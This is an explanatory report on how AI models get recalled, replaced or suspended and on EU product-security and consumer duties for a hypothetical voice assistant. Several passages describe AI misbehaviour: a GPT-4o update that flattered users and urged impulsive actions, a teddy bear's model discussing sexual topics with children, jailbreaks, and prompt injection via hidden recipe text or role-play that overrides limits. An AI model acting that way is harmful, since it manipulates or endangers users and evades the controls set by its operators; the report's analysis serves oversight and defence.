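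Their findings help explain why reports stall before they reach the provider. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one applied to their flaw. Reporting forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Most asked only for the model's name, or left the rest to free text, although a provider needs the version, the location and how the person reached the model. The voice assistant's maker knows all of these details and the household knows none, so the report is much more useful if the maker passes it on.

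Reports also tend to stay with whichever company receives them. Developers' forms cover only their own systems, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects both. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations might need a day or more to fill in the forms. Some researchers post jailbreaks on social media instead, where attackers can read them too. Providers may not fix a flaw even after it is reported. Piao and colleagues describe a hidden-character attack that worked on several commercial language systems. Researchers reported it, but most of the providers did not fix it at the time.

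The channel for passing reports from the provider back to product makers is the least developed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes coordination centres that would send each report to everyone subscribed to a matching tag. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", for example, and a product maker could subscribe to the tag of the model it uses. Longpre and colleagues have built a similar tool, FLARE-AI, which prepares one report for many recipients. When they released it in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations, and they left for future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning and API connections. In the EU, the product maker has a separate duty to tell the authorities within 24 hours when it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, but this duty doesn't cover a misheard oven command because no attacker is involved.

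Providers have one good reason to keep a flaw secret, which is that publishing it helps attackers until someone fixes it. In ordinary software, the secrecy ends when the patch comes out. A model flaw may never be patched in that sense, so the provider has to choose another time to tell its customers and could put it off indefinitely.

### From a filter in one product to full removal

O'Brien and colleagues wrote their framework in 2023 for models that developers control through an API. They sorted the possible responses into limits on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on what it can do, restrictions on what people may use it for, and shutdown. They argued that a developer with several narrow measures ready could act early and would break fewer products. The table shows how each response affects a product that depends on the model, starting with the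 mildest.

| Response | Who can do it | Cost to dependent products |
|---|---|---|
| Check or filter in the product | Product maker | Work for the maker; some proper commands refused |
| Filter at the provider | Model provider | No work at first, but harmless requests may start to fail |
| Return to an earlier version | Provider; product maker, if the older version still runs | Loss of improvements; old faults come back |
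| Limits on use | Provider or cloud host | Fewer requests, fewer features, or no access for some makers |
| Full removal | Provider or host, sometimes on a government's order | Every request fails until the maker switches models |

Adding a check to the product is usually the quickest fix, since the maker needs nobody's permission. Asking for the user's confirmation works for oven commands because they are easy to recognise. A rule that recognises when a conversation with a child has turned sexual would be much harder to write, and the maker of a talking toy would probably need a second AI model, which would make its own errors.

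A filter run by the provider protects every product at once, including those whose makers don't know about the flaw. But it can also block harmless uses, and a product maker can't loosen it unless the provider offers a way to do so. Anthropic acknowledged in its June 2026 statement that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad.

Returning to an earlier version worked well for OpenAI after its GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 made the model flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which the company recognised as a safety concern for people's mental health. OpenAI started to reverse the update on 28 April and finished by 30 April (Goldman, 2025, in Fortune). The changed model was a custom version for ChatGPT that had already had five major updates, according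 to an extract published by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Products that called a dated snapshot of GPT-4o kept the behaviour their makers had tested.

The reversal was easy because the flaw arrived with the update. If a flaw has been in a model since its release, the only earlier version is an older model, which may be less capable and may have the same flaw. The older models may also be unavailable. By the time a maker discovers a problem in a three-year-old snapshot, the provider will probably have retired every earlier version.

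### The teddy bear that lost its model

A provider can also cut off one customer and leave the model running for everyone else. FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold a $99 talking teddy bear named Kumma that used GPT-4o by default. In November 2025 the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a US consumer organisation, reported that the bear gave children dangerous instructions and discussed sexual topics. Futurism reported that it explained sexual fetishes in depth. In a passage quoted in eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, PIRG's testers said they were surprised at how readily the bear took up a sexual topic they had introduced and added new ones.

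OpenAI confirmed to PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics*. FoloToy told PIRG that it had stopped selling all its products and begun a safety audit. But when AFP checked the company's website soon afterwards, the bear was on sale again at the same price, now described as running on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by ByteDance. Later that month Futurism found two versions of GPT-5.1 among the models that customers could choose for the bear, so OpenAI had apparently restored the company's access.

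FoloToy said it halted sales because of the concerns in PIRG's report, so it is unclear whether losing OpenAI's models affected that decision. Despite the suspension, the bear was soon back on sale, because FoloToy could buy a model from another company. It replaced the model within weeks, which was hardly enough time to test how the new one talks to small children over long conversations. Families who already owned the bear had no say in these decisions, and whether their toy stopped talking depended on how quickly FoloToy connected it to another model.

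When a product built on a model proves unsafe, the provider has to decide whether the fault lies in the model or the product. FoloToy had put GPT-4o, which could discuss sex with adults, in a toy for children. Because OpenAI treated this as a breach of its policies by FoloToy, it could act without changing GPT-4o for anyone else.

### A government order: Claude Fable 5

Companies have been withdrawing AI models entirely for longer than product makers may realise. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic messages, and that Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it invented facts. Few products depended on either. The 2023 framework raised the concern that companies would hesitate to pull a model once many applications relied on it. In June 2026, a company pulled a model it wanted to keep running, because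 the US government left it little choice.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 three days before Friday 12 June, when it received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, a more powerful model for cybersecurity work, with added safeguards. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone. Simon Willison had been running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It received a normal reply just before 9:58 p.m. and, a minute later, an error message that the model was not available, with a recommendation to use the older Opus 4.8 (Willison, 2026). Customers had less than five hours' notice, compared with the 60 days Anthropic promises before a planned retirement.

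Officials feared that people could get round Fable 5's guardrails, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic said the letter gave no details. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, nobody could release new frontier models. The government was worried about the underlying model, Mythos 5, because a way past Fable 5's safeguards could open up its cyber abilities, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* explains. A reported fear that a Chinese-linked group might gain access rests on anonymous sources.

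On 26 June the Commerce Department eased the controls, allowing Mythos 5 to return for certain trusted partners. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In return, according to The Next Web, Anthropic promised to look for security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic also added a classifier, a program that detects and blocks attempts to use the exploit, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, with usage capped at half the normal weekly limits until 7 July.

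Anthropic first used the most severe response in the table and ended up with a filter. This suggests a filter might have been enough from the start, but Anthropic needed time to build it, and the public evidence doesn't show how dangerous the exploit was in the meantime.

The ban immediately affected people who had already built on Fable 5. A ServeTheHome writer's development project stopped, and the writer found the older Opus models much less accurate for the project. Security teams lost Mythos 5 while using it to find weaknesses in their own systems. More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

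Still, a withdrawal can probably be more disruptive than this one was. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so most customers still had a working setup on an older model, and the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. If the order had covered a model that products had used for a year, many makers would have had no tested replacement. The voice assistant's fixed snapshot would not have helped, since it would have been switched off too.

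The order also matters to European product makers because it applied to foreign nationals, which would include nearly every household that buys the voice assistant in the EU. Anthropic could in theory have kept the models running for Americans only, but the assistant would still have stopped working in the EU. A maker in the EU therefore has to consider orders from Washington as well as from its own authorities, including the European Commission, which can also order a model off the market.

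Lawyers soon gave practical advice. Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, advised organisations to start planning for AI models to become unavailable, and the law firm Steptoe advised against letting anything critical depend on a single model. O'Brien and colleagues had gone further in 2023, asking developers to arrange fallbacks with their customers in advance and to keep a list of safety-critical customers who could retain access when everyone else lost it. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, emergency services stay connected while the developer limits other users. In another, the developer cuts off even the listed customers because attackers might take over their accounts. A maker whose product controls heating in winter has good reason to ask its provider whether such a list exists, but it should have its own fallback anyway. The error message that Willison received named a substitute,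 but each customer had to make the switch.

### Copies that nobody can call back

The order against Fable 5 took effect in one evening because every copy ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't shut down the systems that other people build with them, as *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* acknowledges. The guidance, from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, suggests that the developer of a specialised open model notify its partners of significant incidents and consider ending support. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their framework because the restrictions they proposed would be largely unenforceable.

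A developer can still remove an open model from its own services. In November 2025, Google removed its open-weight Gemma models from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her. People who had downloaded Gemma kept their copies, and products running on those copies were unaffected.

Since 2023, the gap between open and closed models has narrowed in some dangerous areas. A joint report issued on 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American AI developer had found that the model could build complete cyber exploits by itself, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.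 Users can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The US government could have Fable 5 switched off over a jailbreak, but it has no equivalent measure for Zhipu's model.

The chairmen of the two committees were mainly concerned about dependence on Chinese models. Over seven months, their investigators looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used such models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen predict that if Chinese models become established, removing them will take several years and billions of dollars. They compare this to Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but small carriers kept buying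 their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

The comparison holds better for finding the models than for replacing them. An engineer can check the label on a mobile phone mast's equipment, but a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product, and the buyer may never learn where it came from. Replacing a model needs no physical work on site, though, and the chairmen's own foreword estimates that it takes months. Kim's data on code changes suggest that the work can be quite small for simple applications and much larger for fine-tuned ones. Months for each product could well add up to years for a whole economy, since many companies would first have to discover that they have the model. The chairmen also want the US to fund its own open-weight models, which gives them a reason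 to stress the harm of delay.

One of the 12 recommendations is an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product, like the ingredients list on food. It would let a product maker find out within a day whether a warning applied to its product, though it would not trigger a recall. Without one, the maker may depend on a supplier's memory of which model the supplier adapted two years ago.

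If the voice assistant's maker ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it could test a replacement and then switch every home to it at once. If the model were stored in each speaker, the maker would have to send the replacement to every device, and any speaker disconnected from the internet would keep using the old model.

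## The EU duty to keep products secure for years

The maker of the voice assistant cannot repair the model it depends on, but the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation 2024/2847, will still require the maker to deal with the device's security flaws until 2035. The Act sets cybersecurity rules for connected products sold in the EU. It makes the product maker, which it calls the manufacturer, responsible even if other companies made most of the parts.

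On 27 July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on interpreting the Cyber Resilience Act, as document C(2026) 5252, after consulting on a draft in March. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the authorities that enforce product rules will probably use it to interpret the Act consistently, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Jones Day.

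### Which products the Act covers, and from when

The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that people will foreseeably connect to a device or a network, such as phone apps, routers and smart speakers. A product includes its manufacturer's remote data processing, which is software that the manufacturer designed, that runs elsewhere, and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The Act therefore covers both a smart home device and the cloud software that lets someone control it from the office.

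Software that people use only through a website is mostly outside the Act. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of the final guidance, software counts as a product only if the user obtains it and runs it on their own systems. Someone who opens a web application in a browser never receives a copy. Browser extensions are in scope because they run on the user's computer, and so are web pages that support a product's functions. The March draft of the guidance, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), gives the example of a login page that issues the credentials a device needs to operate.

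A company that offers a chatbot on its website therefore has no support period under this Act, while a company that offers the same chatbot as a phone app does, even if both call the same model. This is because the Act builds on the EU's older rules for goods, which attach duties to the supply of a product. A separate cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, covers medium-sized and larger cloud companies.

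The duty to report exploited flaws began on 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy Thomas Murray, confirms that the reporting duty also covers products already on the market. The other duties cover only products that the manufacturer first supplies on or after the 2027 date, and older products that it changes significantly after that date. For hardware, the date applies to each unit, so two identical speakers can fall under different rules if the manufacturer ships one to shops in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. For downloadable software, every copy of a version counts as supplied on the day the manufacturer first offered that version. The voice assistant goes on sale in January 2028, so the whole Act applies to it, provided that the maker shipped no units to shops before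 11 December 2027.

### How long the support period lasts

Article 13(8) requires a manufacturer to handle vulnerabilities in its product, including those in components, throughout a support period that the manufacturer sets. The period must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product. Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, lists the criteria in full. The manufacturer must consider reasonable user expectations, the nature and intended purpose of the product, and any EU law that determines its lifetime. It may also consider the support periods of similar products from other companies, the availability of the operating environment, official guidance, and the support periods of third-party components that provide core functions.

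The support period must be at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time than that. The Commission expects longer support for products that people will use for longer. Since buyers can expect to use the voice assistant for seven years, its maker should support it for seven, until January 2035. Many companies instead read the rule as "five years and done", according to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a software vendor's guide.

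The model's short life is a weak argument for a shorter support period, even though the model provides the assistant's core function and will last little more than a year. The maker may consider the support periods of components, but it must consider what users expect, and few households know which model their speaker uses or when its provider will retire it. The five-year minimum also applies however short-lived the components are, unless the maker can show that people will stop using the speaker sooner. A short-lived component might justify choosing seven years over eight, but probably not two years over seven. The maker must record its reasoning in the technical documentation, which the authorities can ask to see. If they find that support periods for some type of product are too short, the Commission can set a minimum for that type.

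The manufacturer must clearly state, at the time of purchase, the month and year in which support ends. Where technically feasible, the product must also notify its users when that date arrives. Each speaker counts separately, so a unit first supplied in January 2030 with the same expected life needs support until January 2037. The manufacturer could print later dates on later boxes or choose one late date for all units. A manufacturer that is going out of business must first warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but the Act does not oblige any other company to take over the support.

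Under Article 13(10), a manufacturer that has released a substantially modified version of its software may fix vulnerabilities only in the latest version, as long as owners of earlier versions can get it free and without extra costs to adapt their equipment. The Commission's draft does not count staff time, routine testing or ordinary configuration as extra costs, but it does count buying new hardware. If the maker stores a small model in each speaker and its 2031 software needs more memory than the 2028 speakers have, the maker would have to keep fixing the old software for those speakers. Any security update the maker releases must also stay available for ten years or the rest of the support period, whichever is longer.

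Article 13(10) helps with the maker's own versions, but nothing in the Act obliges the provider of a general online model to keep a snapshot running.

### Where another company's model fits

The draft treats processing that happens away from the device as part of the product if the product would lose one of its functions without it, and if the manufacturer designed and developed the software or had someone do so under its responsibility. That processing must then meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements. If only the first condition is met, the manufacturer should treat the service like a component.

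| Arrangement | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Model downloaded into the speaker | Third-party component |
| Model called as a general online service | Treated like a third-party component |
| Model built to the maker's order and owned by the maker | The maker's own remote data processing |
| The maker's own server software that calls the model | The maker's own remote data processing |

The second row describes the voice assistant. The speaker cannot understand commands without the model, so the answer to the first question is yes. The provider designed the model for thousands of customers, so the answer to the second is no. None of the draft's five worked cases involves an AI model, but two are similar. In one, a bank's app uses another company's chat service for customer support. In the other, e-reader software keeps customers' books in another company's online storage. The Commission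 treats the outside service as a component in both cases.

The final guidance keeps this distinction. Thomas Murray's summary of it separates processing that belongs to the product from third-party components that require due diligence, and Addleshaw Goddard lists the same elements of the definition as the draft did. Recital 12 of the Act also excludes cloud services that other companies design outside the manufacturer's responsibility, so the classification does not depend on the guidance alone.

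Under the draft, a model built to order counts as the manufacturer's own processing only if the supplier builds it solely for the manufacturer, to the manufacturer's specifications, and the manufacturer owns the result instead of licensing it. Few speaker makers could afford that. The draft is less clear about a model that the maker has fine-tuned on the provider's platform. It excludes "slightly modified versions" of an existing service, and a general model trained further on a few thousand household commands seems to fit that description. But the maker chose the training data, so it would have trouble blaming the provider for a weakness that those data introduced.

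The voice assistant also includes software on its maker's servers that receives the speech, adds instructions, sends the request to the provider and turns the answer into an oven command. This software clearly belongs to the maker and must meet the Act's requirements, even if the maker rents the servers. If the maker ran an open-weight model on those servers, the surrounding software would still be the maker's own processing, and the model would be a third-party component inside it.

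The provider of a downloadable model may have duties too. If it charges for the model, it is probably a manufacturer under the Act, whereas someone who publishes open-source software for free, without otherwise making money from it, generally is not. Whether a file of weights counts as software is debatable, since the Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers that code reads. Even if weights are not software, the speaker's maker still has to secure the whole product.

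### What the maker must check, and whom it must tell

Before selling the speaker, the maker must assess its cybersecurity risks, including those that come from the online model. The Act does not regulate how the provider runs its data centres, so the maker has to deal with these risks in the product itself. In the draft, the Commission suggests that the product should require cryptographic proof that remote commands are genuine and should stay secure during an outage. The Commission does not accept cost as a reason for leaving a serious risk untreated, and a warning in the manual cannot make up for poor design. If the maker can't control a risk, it may have to change the product or remove the function.

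Manufacturers must supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and everyone in the industry knows that jailbreaks and hidden instructions can manipulate language models. A strict reading of the rule might therefore keep every product that contains one off the market. But the requirement depends on the risk assessment, and the Commission accepts that some risk always remains. An exploitable vulnerability is one that an adversary could use under practical conditions. The maker can therefore assume that attackers will sometimes control what the model says and limit what they can do with it. For example, if ordinary software keeps an oven off until someone presses a button on it, a hijacked model can't switch it on and start a fire. This reading seems more sensible than the strict one, though no court has tested it.

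Due diligence covers components made by others. Recital 34 lists four possible checks. The maker can look for the CE marking, which shows that the component's manufacturer has declared that it meets EU rules. It can also check whether the component receives regular security updates, search public databases for known vulnerabilities, and run security tests. These checks suit a software library better than an online model. An online service has no CE marking under this Act, and a fixed snapshot is not supposed to change, so the maker can learn little from a lack of updates. Testing is probably the most useful check, and it should include attacks as well as ordinary household commands.

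The Commission's draft also allows the maker to rely on evidence that the provider complies with NIS2 or holds a recognised security certificate, such as ISO 27001. Such evidence mainly concerns how a company protects its systems, so it may show that outsiders are unlikely to steal the speech recordings, but not that the model will ignore a malicious instruction hidden in a recipe. The draft recommends writing security guarantees into the contract and encourages manufacturers to make sure their suppliers tell them about changes. A small company buying on a large provider's standard terms may not get the guarantees or the notices.

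When the maker finds a vulnerability in a component, Article 13(6) requires it to tell whoever maintains the component and to deal with the vulnerability in its own product. If it has written a fix, it must share it. The draft limits the reporting duty to flaws in the component itself, in the version the maker uses. If the model obeys hidden instructions only because the maker's software passes it web pages without marking them as untrusted, the flaw is in the integration, so the maker must fix it but need not report it. According to Addleshaw Goddard, under the final guidance manufacturers should use the maintainer's established reporting channel, and they need not report a flaw if they can confirm that the maintainer knows about it. Article 13(6) is less certain to apply directly to an online model, which is only treated like a component, but a maker would be unwise not to report.

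The model's provider may have no matching duty to warn the speaker's maker. A company that offers a general model only as an online service is not the speaker's manufacturer, and the Act does not require it to tell the maker about a new jailbreak. The maker's contract with the provider has to require that warning.

A component can also lose support before the product does. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), which is separate from the guidance, covers this case under Article 13(8), which makes the manufacturer responsible for vulnerabilities in components until the product's own support ends. The manufacturer can replace the component, patch it, disable the function that uses it or reduce the risk in some other way. If the voice assistant's maker had stored an open-weight model in each speaker, it could choose any of these options, although patching a model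 is difficult.

A product maker can't patch an online model run by another company. An old software library keeps running after its maintainer stops fixing it, so attackers can still exploit it, whereas a retired online model no longer answers requests and can't be attacked. The risk is higher before retirement, when the provider still runs the model but no longer puts much work into its safeguards.

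### When a change of model makes a new product

The law treats a product as new after a substantial modification. Article 3(30) defines a substantial modification as a change made after the product reaches the market that affects compliance with the Act's cybersecurity requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. The manufacturer must then repeat the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the product meets the requirements.

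This could be expensive for the maker of the voice assistant. Annex III of the Act lists general-purpose virtual assistants for the home among its "important" products, class I. Makers can assess these products themselves only if they fully apply a recognised EU standard, specification or certification scheme that covers the product's main function. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products for compliance. By late July 2026 the EU had not formally recognised any such standard, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's independent guide, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Some recognised standards should exist by 2028, but the maker still has good reason to avoid a new assessment every time it changes the model.

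The size of a change does not determine whether it is a substantial modification. In one of the draft's examples, a "remember me" login option is a substantial modification because it stores login tokens that an attacker could steal, and the manufacturer had not considered that risk. The draft suggests asking whether an update opens new routes for attackers, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of attacks already in the risk assessment. The next table applies these questions to the voice assistant.

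| Change | Substantial modification? | Closest example in the March draft |
|---|---|---|
| The provider changes the model or its filters | No | A cloud supplier makes a major change to its service |
| The maker moves to a successor model, as its risk assessment foresaw | Probably not | Encryption software switches to a stronger method its maker had planned for |
| The maker moves to another provider without having planned for it | Probably | A program starts to rely on an outside company to manage its encryption keys |
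| The maker replaces a model in the speaker with an online one | Yes, unless planned | A program stops encrypting files locally and sends them to a remote service |
| The maker lets the new model control door locks | Yes, unless planned | A dashboard that only displayed machine data gains control of the machines |

The first row is based on a single sentence in the draft guidance, where the Commission's reason is that the manufacturer is not responsible for the outside service. The law firms Orrick and Addleshaw Goddard do not discuss the point in their summaries of the final guidance, so a manufacturer should check the adopted wording before relying on it. Either way, the manufacturer must update its risk assessment when the provider makes such a change, and may have to add safeguards or find another provider.

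This gives makers an incentive to accept every automatic upgrade. If Google reroutes the speaker's requests to a newer model, the change may not count against the maker, but a maker that chooses the same model itself, even after weeks of testing, has to work out whether it has made a new product. However, on services such as Azure, the maker is the customer and often decides whether to allow automatic upgrades, so an authority could reasonably hold it responsible for that decision.

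A better approach is to plan for replacements in the first risk assessment. In several of the draft's examples, a new function is not a substantial modification because the manufacturer had already assessed its risks and prepared safeguards. The maker can't describe a future model, but it can set conditions for one. For example, each new model might have to pass the same attack tests, receive no more data than the old one and control no additional devices, while a separate program continues to check every oven command. This resembles the change plans that US medical device makers can submit to the FDA, except that no authority approves the maker's plan in advance. If an authority later decides that the conditions were too vague, the maker will have supplied a new product without the required assessment.

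Switching to another provider is the hardest case, because every household's speech would go to a different company through a different interface. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the final guidance names materially altered data flows and new externally reachable interfaces as possible signs of a substantial modification, even when the update is for security. The maker could argue that it has only replaced one outside model with another, and that attackers have no more ways in than before. This argument might succeed if the first risk assessment covered a standby provider.

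Security fixes usually do not count as substantial modifications, but replacing a model rarely changes only security. The new model may resist attacks better but also phrase answers differently and use tools in a different order. Under recital 39 (reproduced in Springlex, 2024), combining a new feature with a security update does not exempt a manufacturer from assessing whether the change is a substantial modification.

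If a change counts as a substantial modification, the maker can reuse tests and documents for the parts that have not changed. It must reconsider the support period, but Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the period does not automatically restart or grow longer. For speakers that the maker supplied before 11 December 2027, the final guidance requires only the modified part to comply with the Act, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), which describes changes that an industry coalition had asked for. Under the draft guidance, a substantial modification brought the whole product under the Act.

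### How many replacements seven years requires

If each model lasts the median 15.8 months and the maker adopts its replacement on launch day, supporting the voice assistant until January 2035 would take five replacements, in about May 2029, September 2030, December 2031, April 2033 and August 2034. If the maker needs four months to test and switch to each model, it would take seven. The total also depends on how long the maker keeps selling the speaker, because that affects how long support must last.

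| Support needed | Replacements, if adopted on launch day | Replacements, if adopted four months later |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years (the legal floor) | 3 | 5 |
| 7 years (speakers supplied in January 2028) | 5 | 7 |
| 9 years (speakers supplied until January 2030) | 6 | 9 |

In the right-hand column, the last replacement always falls within two months of the end of support, so the maker might avoid it by paying for extended access to the old model. The number of replacements also depends on the provider. Based on the median model lives in the earlier sample, a maker would need six replacements over seven years with Anthropic and four with OpenAI, even if it adopted each model on launch day. All these figures hold only if models last as long in the 2030s as they do now, which nobody can know.

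Each time the speaker moves to a new model, the maker must test that model against attacks, review the provider's evidence, update the risk assessment and decide whether the change is a substantial modification. The price of the speaker should cover seven rounds of this security work in seven years, because most buyers will pay only once.

### Reports and fines

Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the security of their products. They submit reports to a national computer security response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, through a single online platform that opened on 11 September 2026.

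Suppose a researcher tells the voice assistant's maker on Monday 5 March 2029 that criminals have hidden text in recipe websites. When someone asks the speaker to read out a recipe, the text makes the model turn the heating to maximum. The maker has to investigate promptly, but the reporting deadlines start only when it has a reasonable degree of certainty that the attacks are happening. If that is at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, it must send an early warning by 10 a.m. on Thursday and a fuller notification by 10 a.m. on Saturday, 72 hours after becoming aware. On Monday 12 March it stops the speaker from reading web pages. Because this is a mitigating measure, the final report is due 14 days later, on 26 March. For a severe incident, such as a break-in to the server that sends commands to the speakers, the final report would be due a month after the 72-hour notification.

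The maker must also tell the affected users, and all users where appropriate. It may leave out technical details that would help other attackers. It should write down when it became certain of the attacks, because the reporting platform did not record that time for exploited vulnerabilities at launch, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

In this example the weakness may lie in the provider's model, which many other products use. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance requires the maker to report such a flaw only if attackers have exploited it in the maker's own product. If the maker learns that the same attack has worked on another company's speaker, it can choose whether to report, but it must still protect its own speakers and tell the provider. The reporting duty continues after support ends, so in 2036 the maker would have to report attacks on the 2028 speakers, although it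 would no longer have to repair them.

Companies that breach the essential cybersecurity requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as noze reports from Article 64. The same maximum applies to breaches of the manufacturer's duties in Articles 13 and 14, which include the support period, due diligence and reporting. The limit is €15 million for a company with a turnover below €600 million, and €50 million for one with a turnover of €2 billion. If a product does not comply during its support period, the manufacturer must correct it immediately, or withdraw or recall it as appropriate, and a recall could cost a small speaker company more than a fine.

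### What the Act leaves out

The Act doesn't cover errors that no attacker caused, such as the misheard oven command or a wrong cooking temperature for chicken. If hidden text on a recipe website causes the same oven command, the maker must report the flaw and deal with it, although the danger to the household is the same.

Some cases fall between the two. A landlord might limit the heating in a rented flat to 21 degrees, and a tenant might find that the assistant ignores the limit if asked to pretend the flat is a hospital. The tenant has got round a control, so this looks like a vulnerability, although few people would call the tenant an attacker. According to Orrick, the Commission has said it may issue more guidance on how this Act fits with the AI Act, and that guidance may cover such cases.

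The Act also does little for people whose product stops working. Annex I requires manufacturers to protect the availability of a product's essential functions, including after an incident. That requirement concerns attacks and failures, and applying it to a provider's commercial decision to retire a model would stretch its meaning. The maker could therefore switch off voice control when the provider retires the snapshot and still comply with the Act, which leaves buyers to rely on consumer sales law. Product liability law governs compensation for damage caused by a missing security update.

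## Whether a product must keep working after its model is gone

Suppose a household buys the voice assistant from an electronics shop on 1 March 2028 for €200. The box shows it turning an oven on and off. On 1 June 2030 the provider retires the speaker's model, and the maker moves every home to a successor. In the maker's tests the new model sometimes turned the oven on when asked to turn it off, so the maker has disabled oven control. The speaker still plays music, controls the heating and gets its security fixes on time. The maker has complied with the Cyber Resilience Act, but the household has lost a feature it paid for.

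Any right a buyer has to a product that keeps working after its model is gone comes mainly from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/771* (2019), the Sale of Goods Directive, which EU countries have written into their national laws. The directive covers sales by businesses to consumers, so a landlord who buys speakers for rented flats has to rely on the contract instead.

### What the shop has to deliver

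The directive has rules for "goods with digital elements", which are physical products that contain or connect to digital content or a digital service and cannot perform their functions without it. The voice assistant fits because it can't understand a command without the model. A digital service that comes with the goods under the sales contract counts as part of the purchase whoever supplies it, and in case of doubt the law presumes that the contract includes it. The shop therefore can't send the household to the AI company, even though that company runs the model.

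The speaker must have the features the contract promises. It must also do what similar speakers normally do and have the qualities a buyer can reasonably expect, including durability, which the directive defines as the ability to keep working as required through normal use. Advertising and labels, including the maker's, help determine what a buyer can expect. The shop is bound by these public statements with few exceptions, such as when it can show that it could not have known about them. That would be hard to show for a picture on a box the shop stocked.

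Small print saying that features may change gives the seller little protection either, because contract terms that reduce these rights in advance do not bind the consumer. A shop can sell a speaker that falls short of normal expectations only if it tells the buyer about the specific shortcoming and the buyer expressly and separately accepts it. So a warning that the speaker may stop controlling the oven when a model is retired would need its own tick box at the checkout.

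### How long the duty lasts

The shop is liable for faults that existed at delivery and appear within two years. If the contract provides for an online service over a period of time, the shop is also liable for faults in that service that arise later, during the first two years or the whole contract period if that is longer. On 1 June 2030 the speaker is 27 months old, so the shop is liable for a fault that first appears then only if the contract still provides for the service on that date.

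| How the household gets voice control | Shop's duty in June 2030 |
|---|---|
| Online service, promised until 2035 | Still liable, and must prove that the service was in order |
| Online service, no stated period | Probably ended on 1 March 2030, unless national law or an earlier repair extends it |
| Model stored in the speaker | Must still ensure updates if a buyer can reasonably expect them, perhaps until 2035 |

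The last row comes from a separate duty to make sure the buyer hears about and receives the updates needed to keep the product in conformity with the contract. For software supplied once, the duty lasts as long as the buyer can reasonably expect, given the product's type and purpose. For an online service supplied continuously, it lasts two years or the contract period, whichever is longer. Buyers who rely on an online service can therefore be protected for less time, even though an online model is much more likely to disappear.

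A court might avoid this result by finding a longer promise in the contract. The maker's stated end date for security support is 2035, and the household could argue that nobody expects a speaker to stay secure until then but lose one of its main functions in 2030. The shop would reply that the date concerns only security and that the maker published it to comply with a different law, and the directive doesn't settle the point.

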